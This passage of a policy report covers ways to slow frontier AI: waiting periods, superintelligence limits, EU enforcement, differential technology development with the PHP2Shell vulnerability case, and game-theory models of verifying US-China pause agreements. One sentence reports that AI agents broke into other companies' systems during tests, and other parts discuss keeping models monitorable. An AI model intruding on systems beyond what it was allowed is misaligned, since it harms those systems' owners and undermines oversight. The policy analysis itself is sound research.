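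The term "significantly greater capabilities" would need a careful definition, because a company could otherwise release ten small upgrades, none large enough to trigger the waiting period. The exemption for safety work is also hard to limit, because a better way of making models follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful. Inspectors would need records of what staff asked the model to do, which are easier to arrange if evaluators are already inside the company. The waiting period therefore depends partly on Amodei's third principle.

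### Superintelligence

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. Altman and Brockman therefore propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

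The proposal relies on standards shared between companies and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman would measure the thresholds with perplexity and other evaluations, but perplexity can't show how far a model is ahead of people. Language models have been better than people at predicting text for years, even when they were much worse at most other things.

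Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

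The title of Reason's article states the main objection to the bill. If the law banned only clearly superintelligent systems, a developer might not find out that it had broken the law until the system existed, when it could be too late. Banning precursors avoids this problem, but everyday products already have many traits that could lead to superintelligence, such as skill at programming. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, which is also the difficulty with the waiting period.

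### The European Union's existing powers

The EU's AI Act already gives regulators some of the powers Amodei wants. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' turnover.

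These powers mostly affect release. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the tests in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. If the lawyers are right, a company could withhold a new model from European customers and still use it to build the next one. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Those cases may show how far the exemption extends.

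ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that holding models back from the public doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, but limiting compute or automated research does. The EU can still slow development indirectly. A company that can't sell its best model in Europe has less money for chips, and one that expects to sell there has a reason to do its safety work earlier. But these effects are probably small compared with those of a direct limit on training.

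The American government has also restricted access to models without passing a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order didn't limit what Anthropic could train.

### Enforcement and regulatory capture

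A company may be able to evade a safety law while filing all the required documents. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California and another that it actually uses. Audits have the same weakness if nothing happens when a company fails one. Amodei's proposed power to block models would provide a penalty if officials were willing to use it.

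Officials may not be willing to enforce legal limits on AI. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would create an emergency power to shut models down. It would leave enforcement to a single under-secretary of commerce and permanently override state laws on the same subject. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that nobody else could enforce the rules if that person took no interest. Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. A judge could prevent arbitrary decisions, but a court case might take longer than the few months between one model and the next.

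Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam also makes the familiar charge of regulatory capture.

Anthropic's conduct gives mixed evidence on this charge. Amodei writes that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses critics who say the company's draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar for blocking a model. Anthropic has since said it will revise the part on state law. However, McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently.

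Illinois legislators passed the strictest state rules so far, SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether the largest developers follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes this as a sign that they don't expect it to be a heavy burden. A limit on training or automated research would burden them much more, so their response to a specific bill of that kind would be a better test of whether they want to be slowed down.

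## Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

A limit on training slows useful AI along with dangerous AI. Governments, funders and companies can instead try to change which technologies come first, so that people already have protection when a danger arrives. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development. He thought nobody could reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. He thought people could still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so he recommended slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

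Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) worked the idea out more fully in *Differential technology development*, separating technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. The examples come mostly from a chapter by Sandberg, one of the co-authors, in *Differential Technology Development*.

| Category | What it does | Example in biology | Example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Tools for designing pathogens | Quantum computers that can break today's encryption |
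| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without changing the risky technology | Vaccines and detectors | Encryption that quantum computers can't break |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Animal vaccines that don't spread by themselves | Solar power in place of coal |

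The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they propose using the approach alongside other regulation.

### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

Even if the completion conjecture is true, the harm from a dangerous technology depends on how long people have it without a defence against it. Suppose a tool for designing pathogens takes 1,000 researcher-years to develop and a good defence takes 1,500. If 100 people work on each, the tool arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 15. Suppose also that each year between the two carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

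| Policy | Researchers on tool | Researchers on defence | Tool arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 10 percent |
| Halve all research | 50 | 50 | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 18 percent |
| Double all research | 200 | 200 | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 percent |
| Move 20 people to defence | 80 | 120 | Year 12.5 | Year 12.5 | 0 | None |
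| Add 50 people to defence | 100 | 150 | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 | None |

Both technologies arrive in every row of the table. Slowing all research equally delays the danger but doubles the time people are exposed to it. Moving a fifth of the tool's researchers to the other technology closes the gap between the two arrivals without changing the total number of researchers.

The example leaves out the years researchers need to retrain, and it assumes that the defence is perfect and that work on it can start straight away. If nobody can study the danger until it exists, 100 researchers will need 15 years after the tool arrives, whatever happened beforehand. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he says that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little.

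Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they invented vaccines. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, the Americas would have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called d/acc in 2023. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and quotes his complaint that the plans of both sides in the AI debate give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* treats d/acc as a variation on Bostrom's idea.

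Bostrom and Buterin differ mainly in emphasis. Bostrom wanted to delay dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, and delay requires somebody with the power to impose it. Buterin relies much more on building defences, which anyone can start. 80,000 Hours advertised an investment programme inspired by his idea alongside its interview with him. The programme paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies.

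Sandberg explains why speeding up a defensive technology is easier than holding back a dangerous one. Restraint fails if any one developer misjudges the danger and releases the technology, while a useful defence needs only one funder to get started. If ten funders each independently have a 20 percent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent.

Buterin also supports some restraint. In a January 2025 essay, summarised by Coinlive, he backed legal liability for those who build, deploy and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial computing hardware. He probably needs measures like these, because building defences faster won't help much against a weapon that is far easier to make than to stop.

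### Vaccines and detection before easier pathogen design

Somebody who wants to build a dangerous virus can order pieces of DNA online. DNA synthesis companies can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, but this check may miss a sequence that an AI system has designed to look unfamiliar. Sandberg therefore wants researchers to develop screening that goes beyond such lists. It would have to be in use before good design tools are widely available and work on benchtop machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves.

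Screening will sometimes fail, so detection has to be ready too. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days sooner means catching it at one sixty-fourth of the size. In 2020, about 11 months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genome and the first authorised vaccinations in Britain, but a vaccine against a whole family of viruses could be ready before anyone designed a new member.

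These defences are a good choice because they would be useful against natural epidemics even if nobody ever designs a pathogen. But research on them can be dangerous. To test whether a vaccine will keep working, scientists may look for mutations that evade it, and a list of those mutations would also help an attacker.

### Early access for software defenders

AI models that are good at finding software flaws help whoever uses them first. A developer can therefore give a new model to defenders before it releases the model to everyone, which is called staged access. The defenders need the time for several steps:

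1. Researchers use the model to search widely used software for flaws.
2. Human experts check which of its findings are real.
3. The people who maintain the software write and test a fix.
4. Distributors prepare updates while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret.
5. Users install the update.

Checking the findings of software scans takes a lot of skilled work. By June 2026, the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language PHP, was scanning other software written for PHP. Its security engineer reports in *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that maintainers offered to check the findings themselves, which freed him to produce examples that reproduced each problem.

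### The PHP emergency

PHP runs on around 70 percent of websites. The flaws behind the October 2026 emergency, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The developers had an early warning in 2024, when a developer fixing the findings of the audit described in PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) noticed signs of a problem in how PHP handles running out of memory. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) reports that nobody had yet shown how to attack it, and that the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs. The developers couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled.

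In July 2026 the security company Calif began another audit. OpenAI paid for it under a programme that pairs frontier models with human experts, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
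| 11 August | Calif reports that the flaw allows an attack | 0 |
| About 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record attempted attacks | 67 |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP's developers release the fix, a day early | 71 |
| 23–24 October | Attackers take over 25 firewall and management servers | 73 |
| 19 November | More than half of the affected servers still lack the fix | 100 |

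Defenders used the 71 days before the release to write the fix and get it to Linux distributors. Cloudflare, Microsoft and other companies also prepared temporary protections, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). Secrecy failed at the end, when Calif accidentally published a video of the attack and Chainguard, which had an advance copy of the fix, released it more than six hours early, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Attackers could then study the fix before most users could install it.

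About three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Early discovery is probably one reason there were so few. But experts told ITPro that the attack was harder to carry out on real systems than in a demonstration, and some break-ins may not have been discovered yet.

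Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that a suspected Chinese state group gained lasting access to an American government organisation's internal network. The group's tools included the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, so it would still have had AI if it had been denied the best American models.

The attempted attacks that Amazon recorded before the leak are hard to interpret, because Amazon doesn't know how the attackers learned of the flaws. If the attackers found the flaws independently, the defenders were only just in time. If they heard about them from somebody with advance notice, the defenders' discovery helped the attackers.

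Installing the fix was the slowest step. Censys, a security company, counted over 50 million exposed servers, more than half of them still without the fix on 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives other estimates, from about two million to more than five million. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73 percent of installations were running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported.

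Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a head start might last about that long. That would have been enough time to find and fix these flaws, but probably not to install the fix on most old servers. Defenders will also need a new head start with each stronger model. On 19 November, PHP's developers fixed 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, and a company had found at least one of those with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

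### Technologies that serve both purposes

A model that finds security flaws is as useful for attack as for defence, so it makes little sense to ask whether the defensive technology should arrive first. Staged access partly solves this problem by giving defenders the model before other users. It works less well when a protective measure reveals the danger, as a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs.

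Safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want. The technique also helped turn language models into popular products. Such work can still be worth doing if it brings protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward. In the made-up example, research that delivered the defence three years sooner and the tool one year sooner would cut the exposure from five years to three. But nobody can measure these effects accurately for AI, and in Gan's model, companies respond to better safety by moving faster.

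People who accept the principle may disagree about the order. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Many people who now worry about AI would rather delay superintelligence than speed it up to deal with other dangers.

### Collingridge's dilemma

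The British scholar David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology, users depend on it, and changing it is expensive. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing the order in which technologies arrive, because the best time to choose is early, before the effects are clear.

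People have badly misjudged how inventions and research would affect war. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then used it to design stealth bombers.

Sandberg replies that some effects are easier to foresee. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could tell before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be exceptionally destructive. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. For example, cryptographers are already replacing encryption that future quantum computers could break. Sandberg is less hopeful about predicting the effects of general-purpose technologies such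 as AI, because many of those effects are indirect.

Another reply, from Sandbrink and colleagues, is that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its effects have become clear. Solar panels, for example, have become a substitute for coal more than a century after coal became widespread, and their price has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped. But this reply fails if the first use of a technology could be catastrophic.

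### Levers that can change the order

Nobody directs the whole sequence of inventions, but a defender can still shorten the gap between a danger and the defence against it by developing the defence sooner or delaying the danger.

Funding is the most direct way to change the order in which technologies arrive. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and it blamed a lack of resources and slow decisions for failing to fix the 2024 problem sooner. A few more paid developers might have fixed it before AI made the attack practical. Withholding money is a less reliable way to delay a technology. After Congress barred federal funding for research that harms human embryos in 1996, private funders and some states funded the research instead.

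Controlling publication can give defenders time, but usually not much. The system security companies use to mark who may see a secret isn't legally binding. One of the people who leaked the PHP news said his contact told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*.

Staged access lasts only until a rival releases something similar, and somebody has to choose which defenders get it. A large cloud company is easier to include than a town council running an old website. Waiting periods that exempt safety work apply the same principle inside an AI company.

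Liability can shift companies' research towards safety without anyone directing it. Galasso and Luo studied the makers of medical scanners after widely reported radiation accidents. Patents on radiation safety rose by more than 100 percent relative to patents on other features, according to VoxEU, and the makers also launched more new products. Part of this may be due to publicity and worried doctors rather than fear of lawsuits. Liability would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

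## Agreements between rival states

An American law can hold every American developer to the same pace, but it doesn't bind Chinese ones. If the United States slowed down alone, it would keep its lead only until Chinese developers caught up.

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three months to a year or more. Raschka's December comparison puts the best Chinese model three months behind the best American models on sale. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate of about seven months. President Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Unreleased models could make the true lead longer.

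In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before somebody else reached the frontier.

### Compute, research and copying

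Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and has less compute. Compute grows whether or not anyone pauses, because companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so after t months a country has

K = K₀ · 2^(t/6)

where K₀ is the compute it started with. The leader's capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

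dF/dt = q(F) · (x · K)^λ

Here x is the share of compute that goes into capability research, which is half at full speed. The exponent λ limits the return on extra effort, as in the idea production function. Gan sets it at 0.5, so research capacity doubles once a year while compute doubles twice. The factor q(F) stands for the help researchers get from their own AI, and it rises tenfold along the scale. At full speed the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

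The follower's capability, B, grows in two ways:

dB/dt = a · 2^(t/12) · q(B)/q(0) + δ · (F − B)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its initial speed depends on *a*, and it accelerates as compute grows and AI improves. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, 10.6 percent in the main example, and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

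Because so much of its progress comes from diffusion, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. Suppose four-fifths of its initial pace comes from copying. Once it has closed half the gap, only half as much is left to copy, and its pace has fallen to 60 percent. Near the end it has only its own research, at 20 percent of the original pace. If that research runs at a constant speed a, the follower catches up after

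T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δ · G/a)

months, where G is the gap when the leader halts. With copying four times as fast as the follower's own research, T comes to about twice the original lead.

A leader can also slow down without halting. It stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's compute. But the follower would then come so close that the leader would have almost no time to react to anything.

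Some domestic rules could raise the risk for the world. Gan tests a rule like Amodei's waiting period, under which researchers must use an AI model several months older than the newest. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent when the leader has no rival, but raises it from 80 to 87 percent when a follower is racing to catch up. The risk rises in a race because the leader slows most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower can then draw close.

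If both countries pause and keep up their safety research, neither gains on the other. Gan finds that a joint pause of 12 months lowers the risk from 80 to 27 percent, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the 24-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

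### The response window

A joint pause is worth little if one country secretly carries on. The other has to find out early enough to restart its own work before the cheater overtakes it. Gan calls the time it has to find out the response window. If the country that is behind cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even while both countries keep their promises, because compute continues to grow. A follower that began to cheat after two years would have four times its original research capacity and would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the visible gap had not changed.

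To test whether a pause could last despite this, Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

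| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

As in the race between companies, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Monitoring can change that. Suppose inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of m a month. Within a window of w months, they catch a cheat with probability 1 − e^(−m·w). The other country then restarts, and both end up with the payoff from racing. Cheating doesn't pay if

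m ≥ ln[(V_cheat − V_race) / (V_pause − V_race)] / w

where the three values are 3.2, 1 and 2.5. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Each country pays a cost c for each unit of m, and it will agree only if pausing still beats racing after that expense:

m ≤ (V_pause − V_race) / c

An agreement is possible when enough monitoring to deter cheating burdens each country no more than the pause benefits it. Gan sets c at 27 and the gain is 1.5, so each country will accept at most enough monitoring for 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long.

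| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

After month 18.9, inspectors could still deter cheating, but this would cost the two governments more than they would gain, so they would rather race.

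Deterrence in this sense falls far short of security. Inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

### What would make an agreement last longer

Cheaper monitoring helps most in Gan's example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would remain possible until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would be so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could overtake it.

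The agreement can also commit the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking this too. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of a pause by about a third, from 10 to 6.8 percent in the game. Each country's payoff from pausing then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so it has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
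|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on copying | Never possible |

These dates are illustrative and don't predict how long a real treaty would last. Gan writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The finding that growing compute makes a pause harder to police is more reliable, and holds for every positive window Gan tries.

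One important assumption in Gan's simulation is that a follower gains something by overtaking the paused leader. But even a follower that cheats from the first day doesn't finish first, because the leader restarts after 36 months and finishes at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

The other assumption is that the leader would restart if it caught its rival cheating. If racing carried the 80 percent risk of Gan's main scenario, the leader might prefer to keep waiting, and the rival would know it. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, so an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

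### Three designs for an agreement

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the strictest terms. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require approval for those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored building. The draft would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations easier to hide, but people could keep using existing models.

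A council that began with the United States and China would run the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Countries that did not join would face export controls and sanctions, and possibly more forceful measures if they tried to build superintelligence. The restrictions would last until researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

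The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* allows much more development. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of it, describes how the deal would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect the other's.
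3. Companies keep training models up to a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, once they are confident of the results, they go further.

Plan A argues against a longer halt because it predicts that any deal will eventually break down. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026. Plan A's scenario depends on American leaders making only good decisions, so it's better evidence of what an agreement would need than of whether governments would sign one.

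Finke focuses on how an agreement should end, which most proposals leave vague. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveys defines what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

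| Design | What it limits | Who checks | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | International inspectors and national intelligence agencies | When alignment methods have proved themselves, perhaps after decades |
| Plan A | Capability, under a rising ceiling and then a pause | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | In stages, with a restart around 2040 |
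| Finke | Training compute | Not specified, but a new organisation judges when to relax the cap | After five years, unless the parties agree on new terms |

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. Countries have used such clauses before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. But open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other members can restart their own AI work at the same time.

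Finke recognises that if the cap has a fixed end date, companies can spend its last years preparing for a burst of development, which would add to the overhang. Lifting the cap only when safety conditions are met avoids that problem but invites arguments over whether anyone has met them.

### Checking chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors at those factories could record where each new one goes. Investigators would look for chips already in use by combining sales records with electricity use, satellite images and tips from employees. Plan A estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of them.

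The remaining 1.5 percent could still be a lot, since a country with a million advanced chips would have 15,000 unaccounted for. Plan A calculates that a secret project of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the same group, says that the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

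Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to distinguish training new models from running existing ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need regular physical access at the start, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking. According to Astral Codex Ten, monitoring equipment good enough for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test the methods.

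### Why research is hardest to check

A limit on chips alone, like a cap on training compute, would become less effective as algorithms improved, and a single discovery can achieve what would otherwise take years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues therefore think limits on research are necessary, though they call restricting it "normally a bad idea".

Researchers can invent many new methods with very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to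 notice.

The people with the skills to advance the frontier, perhaps tens of thousands of them, are easier to find than small clusters. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including interviews, search warrants, automated reviews of computer code and rewards for whistleblowers. Such rewards have a good precedent in American financial regulation, where a programme that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in large training runs, which would stop cheats from using monitored data centres to scale up what they had discovered in secret.

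Scher informally expects that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If λ is 0.5 in the idea production function, progress would at first fall to between 10 and 32 percent of its old rate.

These checks work less well once AI does the research. Inspectors can learn about a secret project from human researchers who resign, talk to journalists or ask for asylum, but not from copies of a model running in a hidden data centre. A government would need only chips and a capable enough model to continue in secret. Inspectors could restrict which models run on the chips they monitor, but not on the ones they haven't found. A research ban would therefore be easier to check if countries agreed to it before AI could do most of the research.

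The designs differ on openness. Plan A would make AI research public, so that neither country could hide a breakthrough. In the discussion of the plan's release, a critic argued that someone might then publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it without the other noticing.

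### Slowing a rival through export controls

The United States can also try to lengthen its lead without an agreement, by slowing China. It already restricts sales of advanced AI chips. IFP wants tighter controls on these chips and the machines that make them. It also wants companies to get help stopping rivals from training models on the outputs of American ones.

Gan's model suggests that such measures would gain only a little time. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Using better security to halve diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. Gan doesn't model the cost or feasibility of either.

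Export controls could support an agreement by lengthening the response window, but could make the follower less willing to keep to it. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from pausing, and the last possible month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which American inspectors would find harder to track.

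Astral Codex Ten predicts that China would be more willing to sign from a weaker position, since a country that is losing a race should welcome a tie. This differs from Gan's view partly because the two agreements offer different things. Gan's pause would keep the follower behind by freezing the gap, while Plan A would let both countries rise to the same ceiling. A leader that wants a lasting agreement may therefore have to give up some of its lead.

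Lifland would pressure China only as a fallback. His group hopes an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Pressure would come later because China may see controls imposed during the talks as an attempt to win the race.

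### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei's third step, agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, has barely begun. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans.

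The governments did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

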